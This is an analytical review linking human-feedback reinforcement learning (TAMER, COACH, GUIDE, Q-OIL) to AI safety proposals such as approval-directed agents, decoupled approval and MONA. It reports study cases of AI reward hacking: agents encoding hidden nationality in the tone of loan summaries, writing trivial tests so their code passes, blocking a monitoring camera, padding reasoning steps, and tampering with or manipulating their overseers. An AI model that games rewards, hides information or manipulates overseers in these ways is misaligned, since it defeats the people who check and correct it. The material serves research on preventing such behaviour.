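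The results depended heavily on the trainer. Agents taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. All the agents used the same algorithm and features, so the gap must come from the trainers or from luck. Because Knox and Stone chose the two groups by their results, the gap is larger than the real difference in skill. Technical knowledge does not seem to explain the gap, because the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

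### What held the Tetris agents back?

Short-sighted choices alone did not limit the agents to low scores. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) explains that most Tetris programs also score each possible placement with a weighted sum of features and choose the placement with the highest score. Pierre Dellacherie, who described himself as an average player, chose six features and set their weights by trial and error. His program cleared an average of 660,000 lines. Later programs of the same type cleared 35 million and 51 million.

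Algorta and Şimşek warn that small differences between versions of the game can greatly change the scores. Here the difference favours TAMER, because Dellacherie's version ended games sooner than the simplified version that many researchers used, including those whose rules Knox and Stone followed.

Those programs could choose well one move at a time because their designers had set the weights using the results of whole games. A TAMER agent can't learn from a lost game in this way, so it depends on the trainer to notice which placements caused the loss. So short-sighted learning limits the agent once the trainer can no longer tell which placements are better.

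The agent's features explain part of the gap. Other researchers' algorithms cleared thousands of lines using simple features such as column heights and the number of holes, while Dellacherie's better-chosen features made it possible to clear hundreds of thousands. TAMER's features were also simple, which may well have kept it from reaching Dellacherie's score but is less likely to explain why it stopped at 66 lines.

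The trainers' judgement is a more likely cause. Tetris pieces have four squares and the board is ten squares wide, so clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. An agent that clears 66 lines makes about 165 placements before it loses. An agent this good has stopped making obvious mistakes, and its remaining ones may do no visible harm until many pieces later. At the level of the genetic algorithm, one game would last about 1.5 million placements, or 17 days at one per second, so no trainer could watch enough games to see which of two such agents was better.

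TAMER's trainers had little more than a second to judge each Tetris placement, and people can judge better than they did with more time. Algorta and Şimşek wrote in 2019 that expert players without time pressure still far outperformed the existing programs. An experiment that let trainers pause the game would show how much time pressure limited the agent's performance.

The trainers' explanation is consistent with a limit on their judgement, but it doesn't prove one. They might have seen mistakes that the agent kept making despite correction. Some may have been satisfied, since Knox and Stone also write that trainers usually stopped once the agent performed satisfactorily. In that case, a trainer with higher standards might have improved the same agent further.

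Coarse signals probably mattered less. The trainers had only two keys, but TAMER needs only a correct ranking of the actions in each state. Evidence from a later system, *Pref-GUIDE*, also suggests that fine distinctions in feedback add little. It used recordings of 50 people who had rated agents continuously on a scale. It compared ratings within windows of ten clips, about five seconds long, and kept only which clip in each pair had the higher rating, treating differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. When the feedback was good, agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained to predict the ratings themselves.

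The recordings also showed that in the two tasks that required exploring a maze, the same person often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour. *Pref-GUIDE* attributes this to trainers' rising expectations. This is a worse problem than coarseness, since a finer scale would not make the ratings more consistent.

### Is judging easier than playing?

If trainers can recognize good play that they could not produce themselves, an agent trained on their feedback alone could become much better than they are. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) tested this with the Atari game Bowling. Its agent, also called Deep TAMER, used a neural network to predict the trainer's feedback from images of the screen. Nine people each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes.

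Six of the nine agents beat their trainers' scores, and the other three matched them. On average, the agents overtook the trainers after about seven minutes, and by the end they had overtaken a professional game tester from an earlier study. Standard deep reinforcement learning had scored only 35 to 70 of a possible 270 points, even after days of training.

The trainers' own scores are a limited benchmark because two games are a small sample and the trainers were beginners, playing partly to learn the game. The professional's score is a better benchmark, though it comes from only one person.

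Bowling also suits this kind of teaching. A player may know when to release the ball and still mistime it, whereas an agent can reliably repeat a good throw. The trainer soon sees where the ball is heading, and Deep TAMER could apply a key press to actions from up to four seconds earlier. Trainers could therefore see some of a throw's results before judging it, instead of having to predict them.

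An agent can also become more reliable than its trainer by combining many judgements. Suppose a trainer is right 80% of the time about whether a throw was good. If the errors are independent, the majority of five judgements will be right about 94% of the time. But if the trainer consistently prefers a poor throw, more feedback will only reinforce that mistake.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the Bowling result that trainers' expertise doesn't limit an agent's performance. This is true of expertise at playing, at least in this game, but the result doesn't show that an agent can exceed its trainer's ability to judge. In Tetris, trainers seem to have reached the limit of that ability within five games.

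The experiment also gives the clearest evidence that an agent's representation can limit how good it becomes. Five other people trained the original TAMER on the same images, and it failed to learn a useful policy. Warnell and colleagues think its linear model was too simple for raw pixels. Deep TAMER also learned to compress the images beforehand and reused old feedback, so its neural network may not account for all of the improvement. But the trainers could see what the agent was doing wrong in both cases, so a lack of judgement on their part can't explain the original TAMER's failure.

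### Adding the task's own reward

If someone can program a reward for the task, the agent can use it to correct the trainer's mistakes. Knox and Stone tried this in 2010 with two feedback models from the Mountain Car experiment, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of the 19. They tested eight ways of combining each model with Sarsa(λ) across 500 attempts.

With both models, several combinations finished with faster escapes than either the TAMER agent or Sarsa(λ) alone. Most of these also beat Sarsa(λ) even after Sarsa(λ) had made twice as many attempts. Even the best trainer's feedback therefore left room for improvement in a simple task, but feedback also helped the agent reach a level that Sarsa(λ) did not reach by itself.

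The most effective combination, which Knox and Stone later called *action biasing*, uses the feedback only when the agent chooses an action:

$$a = \arg\max_a\,\big[\,Q(s,a) + \beta\,\hat H(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the value learned from the task's reward, $\hat H$ is the predicted feedback, and $\beta$ sets the trainer's influence. In the 2010 experiments, $\beta$ fell by 2% after every attempt.

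Suppose a trainer has never noticed the short way at the dog's junction. The model predicts +1 for the long way, −1 for the flower bed and 0 for the short way, but the dog has learned from occasional random choices that these routes are worth 3, 1 and 4. If $\beta$ starts at 5, the long way scores $3 + 5 = 8$ and the short way scores 4, so the dog follows the trainer's advice. After 80 walks, $\beta$ has fallen below 1 and the dog switches to the short way, which a TAMER dog with this trainer would never try.

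Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, repeated the test on Mountain Car and added a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing again did well, as did a method that sometimes let the TAMER agent choose the action. Adding the predicted feedback to the task's reward was less effective and made no significant difference in the pole task. In general, methods worked better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they changed the values the agent was learning. This fits the view that feedback is a comment on an action.

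One of the weaker methods also gives evidence about what trainers' feedback means. It used the highest predicted feedback in each state to measure how good the state was, and rewarded the agent for moving to better states. If trainers had been signalling full action values, this measure should have resembled $V^*$ and helped the agent considerably, but it had little effect. Knox and Stone concluded that the feedback mostly showed which actions were better within a state, and contained little information about which states were better. Trainers would produce this pattern if they were signalling advantages, or if they were labelling actions "right" or "wrong". They may also have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about the value of states.

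In 2012, Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning from reward. The trainer's influence grew in situations they had recently judged and faded elsewhere. Agents with this help collected more reward than agents using Sarsa(λ) alone, but the trainer was one of the researchers, and each condition had only three runs.

*GUIDE* tested a hybrid of trainer feedback and task reward on a much larger group of fifty people, none of whom had experience of the algorithm or the tasks. Each person rated the agent continuously for up to ten minutes by moving a mouse over a scale. The agent added each rating to the task's reward and maximized the sum with a discount factor of 0.99. A model of the person's ratings then supplied the ratings for another ten minutes.

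In two of the tasks, which involved finding a treasure or catching another player in a maze, the success rates of *GUIDE* agents were up to 30 percentage points higher than those of agents that learned from the task's reward alone, and up to 50 points higher than those of an improved version of Deep TAMER. All the methods performed about equally in a simplified version of Bowling, so Deep TAMER's large lead in the original game may have depended on how hard that version was for ordinary reinforcement learning.

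The comparison with reward alone shows that human feedback helped. The comparison with Deep TAMER doesn't show how much the added reward contributed, because Deep TAMER also differed in being myopic and in getting coarser feedback from its trainers. To isolate the reward's contribution, researchers would need to remove the reward from *GUIDE* and change nothing else.

Besides correcting the trainers' errors, the task's reward probably kept the agent from learning to avoid the goal. A far-sighted agent that adds up praise can learn to do this, as Knox and Stone's grid-world agents did. In the maze tasks, the task's reward subtracted 1 at every step and added 10 for success. Ratings ran from −1 to +1, so even constant praise could only bring a step's total to 0. No loop could earn a positive total, and finishing was always worth more than wandering. This may be why ordinary people could train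 a far-sighted agent in a task with a goal.

The 15 trainers who did best on six tests of abilities such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes trained better agents than the group as a whole. *GUIDE* reports a significant correlation between test ranking and agent performance, but the coefficient it gives, 7.522, must be an error because correlations cannot exceed 1.

Pooling feedback from several trainers can reduce these differences. *Pref-GUIDE* built a reward model for each person and had the models vote on which of two clips was better. In the more complex tasks, agents that continued learning from the votes beat agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts, which *GUIDE* had treated as an upper bound. Voting removed errors peculiar to one person, but it couldn't remove those that most of the 50 trainers shared. The agents that learned from the votes also had help from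 the task's reward at the start of training.

### Better teaching and corrections

Teaching the trainers can also raise the level an agent reaches. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) asked 20 novices to teach a robot arm to reach a point by rewarding eight of its movements. Half of the novices then practised with a display that showed the ideal reward next to their own. This group's rewards became 83% more accurate, and the error in the robot's path fell by 89%. The other half practised without the display and didn't improve significantly.

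The guided group's rewards also had 64% less error on a task they had not practised, reaching a line. The robot's path error fell by 70%, but this could easily have been due to chance ($p = 0.27$). Sun and colleagues suggest that path error was a poor measure for this task, because several paths earned the same total reward. The study therefore shows that people can transfer what they learn about giving rewards to a new task, but not that this improves the robot's performance.

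The participants were learning to give ordinary rewards, which the robot added up over time. In the practice task, the ideal reward depended on the arm's distance from the target and the size of the movement, but not on its direction. A movement towards the target deserved the same reward as an equally large movement away from it, because later rewards would reflect the benefit of getting closer. Sun and colleagues call this counterintuitive. The novices had to learn not to judge a movement by where it would lead, although TAMER depends on that kind of foresight.

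In recent robotics research, people often take control of the robot briefly instead of rating what it does. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot in three tasks. The researchers judged each action using the values of a separate policy, which they trained by reinforcement learning. The robot's actions were about as good just before people stepped in as at other times, but it had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. These people seem to have reacted to a stretch of behaviour, whereas TAMER treats each signal as a judgement of a single action.

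The human corrections were also imperfect. In the same situations, the robot's final policy chose actions with values at least as high as those of the corrections, so a robot that only copied the corrections would have learned some worse actions. But the values came from a policy trained on the same task reward, so they may have favoured strategies like that policy's.

Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. It gives a corrected action a bonus $b$ and learns two action values:

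$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \approx r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The robot uses $Q_{\text{opt}}$ to improve its policy, but both formulas use $Q_{\text{task}}$ to estimate future value. The bonus therefore raises the value of the corrected action without raising the value of the mistakes that led to it. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a single value for both purposes, larger bonuses reduced the robot's success. Much like action biasing, Q-OIL takes into account future task reward but not future input from the person.

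On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Q-OIL also improved a pretrained two-armed robot, which put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. The robot poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts, compared with three for the competing method. One person supervised the single-arm experiments, so they provide little evidence of how results vary between trainers.

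People may also need to step in less often as software learns to intervene. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions and an 8.6% higher average success rate across five robot tasks than HIL-SERL, an earlier method that learns from corrections and reward.

Q-OIL and HIL-SERL both reward the robot for completing the task, so it can learn when a person's correction was not the best choice. When nobody can program a check for success, the agent has no such evidence, and a mistake its trainers consistently make will remain in its policy.

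## Is this work a precedent for training agents on an overseer's approval?

Some AI safety researchers want to train agents on people's judgement of each action because, for many important tasks, nobody can program a reliable check for success. Their agents would choose actions much as TAMER does, but the aim is to keep agents from earning reward in ways nobody intended, whereas Knox and Stone wanted agents to learn quickly from a trainer.

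### Choosing what the overseer would approve

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. In his essay, which appears online as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a person called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

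$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Hugh's rating of } a\big]$$

In one version, Arthur predicts the score from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Because Arthur only needs to predict the score, Hugh seldom has to rate anything, so one person could oversee many agents.

Hugh should give a higher rating to an action he expects to have better consequences. Arthur can then ignore future ratings, because the rating of the present action already reflects the consequences Hugh expects. But Arthur can't use plans whose merits Hugh would miss. In chess, for example, Arthur makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano suggests improving Hugh's judgement by giving him more time, computers, assistants or advice from Arthur.

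In return, Christiano expects mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do lacklustre work, and Hugh will probably notice. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem.

The rule for choosing actions is the same as TAMER's, but the judgements behind it are very different.

| | TAMER | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
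| Choice of action | Highest predicted feedback | Highest predicted rating |
| Actions the person can judge | Those the agent has just taken | Any action, taken or not |
| Time to judge | Usually less than a second | Hours, mostly hypothetical |
| Help for the person | None | Assistants, computers, other agents |

The closest match to TAMER is a version in which Arthur learns approval from examples. Arthur keeps a model of Hugh's ratings, takes the action with the highest predicted rating, and updates the model whenever Hugh gives a rating. Christiano thought this version was promising, but was less comfortable with it than with versions in which Arthur works from a description of the rating process. He would not have used it where the stakes were high.

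Christiano also describes a case where Hugh's ratings must reflect the stakes as well as rank the actions correctly. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so he crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to a detour, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

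TAMER's designers could rely on the trainer's ranking of actions alone because they assumed the model could learn it in each state. When the trainer knows something the agent doesn't, the size of the signal matters too. A trainer who only checks actions against a fixed policy would give the ratings that lead Arthur to cross the bridge.

### When an action changes its own rating

An agent that ignores future ratings can still interfere with the current one. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can tamper with their feedback, such as a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy.

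Uesato and colleagues draw a direct link to interactive shaping by naming TAMER as a method based on approval. They say that agents should optimize approval with a discount factor of 0, because approval already accounts for an action's overall consequences. They also cite a method called COACH, but they mean the robotics algorithm that learns from corrective advice, not MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm of the same name.

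Suppose the overseer's true approval of action $a$ in state $s$ is $\delta(s,a)$, and the state that follows, $s'$, adds an offset $c_{s'}$ to the rating the agent receives. A myopic agent then chooses

$$\arg\max_a\; \big(\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\big)$$

If a useful action has a true approval of 1 and pressing a hidden button has a true approval of −1, but the button adds 10 to the rating, the agent sees ratings of 1 and 9. It presses the button even though its discount factor is 0.

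In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and learns only from the overseer's rating of the other. If the agent presses the button 20% of the time, the button adds an average of 2 to each action's rating. Ratings then average 3 for the useful action and 1 for pressing the button, so the agent learns to prefer the useful action.

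In the policy-gradient version, the offset cancels out on average for the same reason that a baseline does in the derivation of COACH. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the tampering, but the offset must be the same whichever action the agent asks about. The method doesn't guarantee protection if the agent can persuade the overseer that pressing the button is a good idea, since that raises the rating of only one action. If tampering replaces every rating with the same number, the agent can't learn anything.

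Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment for studying tampering. Standard reinforcement learning agents learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided it and still did the task well. The approval was synthetic and always favoured the actions with the best long-term results. The researchers therefore assumed the foresight that TAMER's designers attributed to trainers and did not test whether people have it.

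### MONA's one-step objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind later combined approval with ordinary reward in a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*, 2025). It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later exploit the fact that it is off.

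A MONA agent maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards and approvals don't count. Disabling the sensor therefore brings the agent no benefit unless that step itself earns reward or looks useful to the overseer.

Without the immediate reward, this rule is the same as TAMER's. At the junction, no first step earns an immediate reward, so the dog chooses its route using only the overseer's estimates.

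Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent can do better than an expert. If $r^A$ is exactly the value of the next state if the expert takes over from there, the agent chooses the action with the highest $Q^\pi$, where $\pi$ is the expert's policy. Its return is at least as high as the expert's from every state. An owner who always walks the long way out of habit, but correctly values all three routes, would therefore end up with a dog that takes the short one, which improves on the owner's behaviour but not on their judgement.

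### Three tests of reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. Only the ordinary agents learned from how an action affected later rewards. Knox and Stone had used a similar design when they trained Mountain Car agents on identical feedback at different discount factors.

In *Test-driven Development*, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. One problem asked for a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests used isosceles triangles, every test would be correct, and a program that always answered "true" would pass.

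Ordinary training led the model to write easy tests of this kind and earn high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code. The results come from ten training runs per method. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected how it learned.

In *Loan Application*, a model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

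The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance stayed the same, at about the best level an agent can reach without using nationality.

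The monitor contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information. The model had tended not to mention nationality even before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one-step optimization removed the incentive to hide information for later use, but little evidence about what an agent can learn from approval.

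*Camera Dropbox* is a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. Agents that optimized over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, while a MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in only one box.

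Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the overseer's foresight in this environment. They took the approval from the value function of a policy that behaved as intended, then added different amounts of noise. As the noise increased, one-step agents did the task less reliably, and the agent had to optimize further ahead to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to succeed but short enough to avoid hacking. But a designer who couldn't detect the hacking would have trouble telling which horizons those were.

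The approval in these experiments came from a language model, an automated monitor or a computed value function, not from people responding live. The experiments show what happens when an agent optimizes approval one step at a time, but evidence that people can supply such approval has to come from other work.

### Approval based on results

Reward hacking returned when approval depended on results. In another version of *Loan Application*, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the reward for its decision as approval for the summary. Although the agent being trained still optimized one step at a time and could not coordinate with its future self, it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which swayed the frozen model.

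Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it achieves. They list six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task after this action | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
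| A better forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result | Any hack that works in the simulator can pay off |
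| The agent finishes the task for real, and the overseer uses the result | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

TAMER's premise that trainers predict an action's effects belongs near the top of this list, but trainers' actual behavior was more mixed. In Tetris and Bowling, they could see some of an action's results before pressing a key, and the +4 press in the TurtleBot lure lesson rewarded an approach that was already finished. Some of the success of interactive shaping may therefore have come from feedback on observed results, which MONA has to exclude.

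Farquhar and colleagues cite the earlier research in a single passage. Citing MacGlashan and colleagues, they write that human feedback "often contains foresight". They also write that researchers can model this feedback as an advantage function and that agents can optimize it myopically. They call these findings complementary to their own work, but add that the findings "do not focus on reward hacking".

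Knox and Stone's experiments support the claim about myopic optimization well. The claim about foresight is stronger than its source supports. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that feedback depends on how the learner currently behaves, but did not show that people predict what an action will lead to. The regret study by Knox and colleagues is better evidence of foresight.

### Learning the approval signal

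An overseer can't rate every step of a long training run, so a practical system would need a model of the overseer's approval, as TAMER needs a model of the trainer's feedback. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a first attempt to test MONA with a learned model of approval. Heath trained one classifier to predict whether behaviour would turn out as intended and another to predict whether it would turn into hacking, then calculated approval as the first prediction minus the second.

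| Agent | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results the MONA researchers had released, so they are not an independent replication. The last row comes from a single training run of 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack.

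The learned approval also penalized behaviour that its classifier associated with hacking. MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't detect hacking, so this setup couldn't test that claim even if a well-trained agent avoided hacking. Heath's pilot mainly shows that an agent can lose most of its ability when a simple model replaces exact approval. Longer training might restore that ability or bring the hacking back.

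### Are errors in approval less dangerous?

Researchers had already argued about whether myopic training was worth its drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 critique by Richard Ngo, who also worked on decoupled approval. Ngo pointed out that training an agent to maximize only the next signal does not make it think only one step ahead. If the signal reflects long-term consequences, the agent may predict it best by working out those consequences itself.

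He also argued that approval and reward are interchangeable in principle. For any approval signal $M(s,a)$, the designer can define a reward

$$r(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

An agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards makes the same choices as one that greedily maximizes approval, because each later term cancels the approval already counted.

This conversion would correct the dog's mistake of taking the long way, which came from summing optimal advantages with a bonus of 1 at every step. At $\gamma = 1$, the totals become 0 for the long way, 1 for the short way and −2 for the flower bed, so the dog would take the short way. These totals equal the trainer's signals for the first steps.

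Ngo's practical objection was that approval makes the overseer do the forecasting. Suppose an agent sends an email and nobody can yet tell whether it was a good idea. An overseer giving approval has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Ordinary reward would let the overseer wait for the reply and reward the result, and the learning algorithm would then pass the credit back to the email.

Waiting for the reply before giving approval would make the overseer's task easier but weaken the protection against manipulation. If a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking things have turned out well, the overseer will approve the whole series in hindsight. MONA's experiment with rolled-out approval later showed a similar weakness.

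Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, replied to Ngo in 2020. He agreed that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking and that approval puts a heavy burden on the overseer. But he saw no reason to convert approval into reward, since the agent would then have to redo the credit assignment the overseer had already done.

Shah mainly argued that small errors in a reward function can make a disastrous policy the best one, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. He gave the example of a boat-racing program that went round in circles to collect points. A person judging each action would not have approved of this. Shah also thought people were better at giving approval than reward, and cited the COACH paper by MacGlashan and colleagues in support.

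The size of the errors alone does not favour approval. Suppose every rating is within $\epsilon$ of the true $Q^*$. The highest-rated action can then be worse than the best one by at most $2\epsilon$, and an agent that makes this mistake at every step loses at most

$$2\epsilon + 2\epsilon\gamma + 2\epsilon\gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If every reward is instead within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, the estimated return of any policy is off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The policy that looks best is therefore at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the true best, which is the same limit. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, both limits are 10.

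Approval is safer only when overseers make certain kinds of error, and interactive shaping provides evidence that people often do. Trainers' generous praise trapped Knox and Stone's far-sighted agents but not their myopic ones, because overrating every action in a state by the same amount doesn't affect a myopic agent's choices. This is good evidence for Shah's view of how people give feedback.

However, if the overseer doesn't realize that a particular action disables a sensor and rates it above the alternatives, a myopic agent will take it. Approvals of the separate steps in a dangerous plan are also not necessarily independent checks, because an overseer who wrongly believes that the plan ends well may approve of every step for that reason.

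Ngo and Shah came to think that they mainly disagreed about whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. Ngo thought Shah had in mind tasks in which the overseer already knows what the agent should do. He expected that overseers would have to predict outcomes when an agent invents new strategies, and that this would bring back many of the problems of reward. Shah thought people usually act on habits and rules of thumb. He also expected overseers to have enough help from AI to be more capable than the agents they judged.

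The studies of trainers don't settle this, because either forecasting or checking actions against a policy already in mind could explain most of the feedback. If trainers mostly check against a policy, they may reject a harmful strategy simply because it is unfamiliar, but they would reject a brilliant one too. For example, Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be excellent. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, since the risks did not yet justify the likely loss of performance.

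### What the trainers never faced

Interactive shaping is a precedent for one part of these proposals. Using live human feedback, agents that considered only the next signal learned a 19-step route through a grid, drove a car out of a valley and carried out several behaviours on a physical robot. They did this without passing credit back from a reward at the end. An agent that optimizes one step at a time can therefore learn tasks that take many steps. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Uesato and colleagues showed this with live human judgement.

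But the trainers usually understood the task better than the agent did. Even the Bowling trainers whose agents outplayed them could recognize a bad throw. The proposals matter most for agents whose plans are hard for the overseer to evaluate, and the shaping experiments included no such agents.

The agents also had almost no means of deceiving anyone. A Tetris program can only place pieces, and no placement hides the board or changes the trainer's mind. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, people did not withdraw praise even when reward-maximizing agents exploited it in full view. This suggests that people might also struggle to stop an agent that conceals what it is doing.

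Language models have many more ways of influencing the people who judge them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a model to maximize user feedback gives it an incentive to manipulate or deceive users who are vulnerable to such tactics. One-step optimization does not remove this incentive, because a single flattering or misleading answer can win approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has a reason to make the overseer think an action will turn out well, and they recommend combining MONA with methods that help overseers judge individual steps.

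Finally, the trainers could watch what happened after each key press. If they had praised a step that turned out not to help, they saw the result and could correct the agent on the next attempt. In the safest forms of MONA, approval does not depend on the outcomes of the agent's own actions, so an overseer could not correct a bad forecast this way. The TAMER and COACH experiments did not hide outcomes from trainers, so they do not show how reliable people's step-by-step judgements would be without that correction.

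## What does the record imply for step rewards based on foresight?

Developers who train language models to reason often score each step of a solution as well as the final answer. The scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a second model that learns to rate steps. The designer of such a system faces the choices that separated TAMER from COACH: what a score means, whether the learner should add scores up, how good a step must be to score zero, and whether old scores are still valid after the learner changes.

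### What does a step score measure?

Ordinary step labels record whether a step is correct, but a correct step need not mean that the model is on the right path, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Other labels are based on what happens after the step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model complete each partial solution eight times and counted the latest step as correct if any completion reached the right answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a score should instead measure how much the step changes the chance of success, a quantity called the advantage.

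Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem from its current step. It could restate the question, which leaves the chance at 60%, take a useful step that raises it to 80%, or make a mistake that lowers it to 10%.

| Next step | Correctness | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Useful step | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Mistake | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
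| Ten restatements, summed | 10 | 6 | 0 |

A learner that sums either of the first two scores can keep increasing its total by restating the question forever. It makes the same error as the dog that added up action values and took the long way. Progress scores are safer to sum because the intermediate values cancel, so the total over a whole solution is the final result minus the chance of success at the start, however many steps the model takes.

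How much progress a step makes depends on which policy would finish the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this policy the *prover*. If the learner is its own prover, the step scores add nothing to a reward for correct answers, because policy-gradient training already works out the learner's own advantages from that reward. (COACH avoids this redundancy because it has no other reward.) A prover that can succeed from anywhere is no more useful, because its chance of success is the same after a restatement as after a useful step. In a task with no penalty for length, the optimal advantage $A^*$ has the same weakness and is 0 for both steps.

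Setlur and colleagues therefore chose provers of middling strength, such as the learner with a few attempts at each problem. In maths training with Gemma 2 models, progress scores made learning five to six times as sample-efficient as a model that rated only whole solutions, and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Their update weights each step by

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the learner, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the step score. The formula has the same shape as action biasing, the method that worked best when Knox and Stone combined a trainer's feedback with a task's own reward. The learner looks ahead to the final answer but takes the step scores one at a time.

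### Padded solutions

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a learner sums scores that are nearly always positive. They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer and up to 1 for each step. Six high-scoring steps could be worth more than the answer. The model learned to write many short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and one solution scored a total of 146.42. The model solved 24.9% of the test problems before training and 11.2% after one pass through the training data. A copy trained only on final answers solved 30.6%.

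The process reward model correctly ranked the empty steps in that solution below the opening steps, with scores of 0.12 to 0.20 compared with at least 0.93. But the empty steps' scores were still positive, so each one added to the total.

This closely resembles the positive circuits that trapped Knox and Stone's agents, since here too finishing ends the supply of positive scores. But a text grows with every step, so the model never returns to exactly the same state, and a length limit keeps the total finite. The scores were also positive for a different reason. Grid-world trainers were generous, whereas this model's scale ran from 0 to 1 and so didn't allow punishment.

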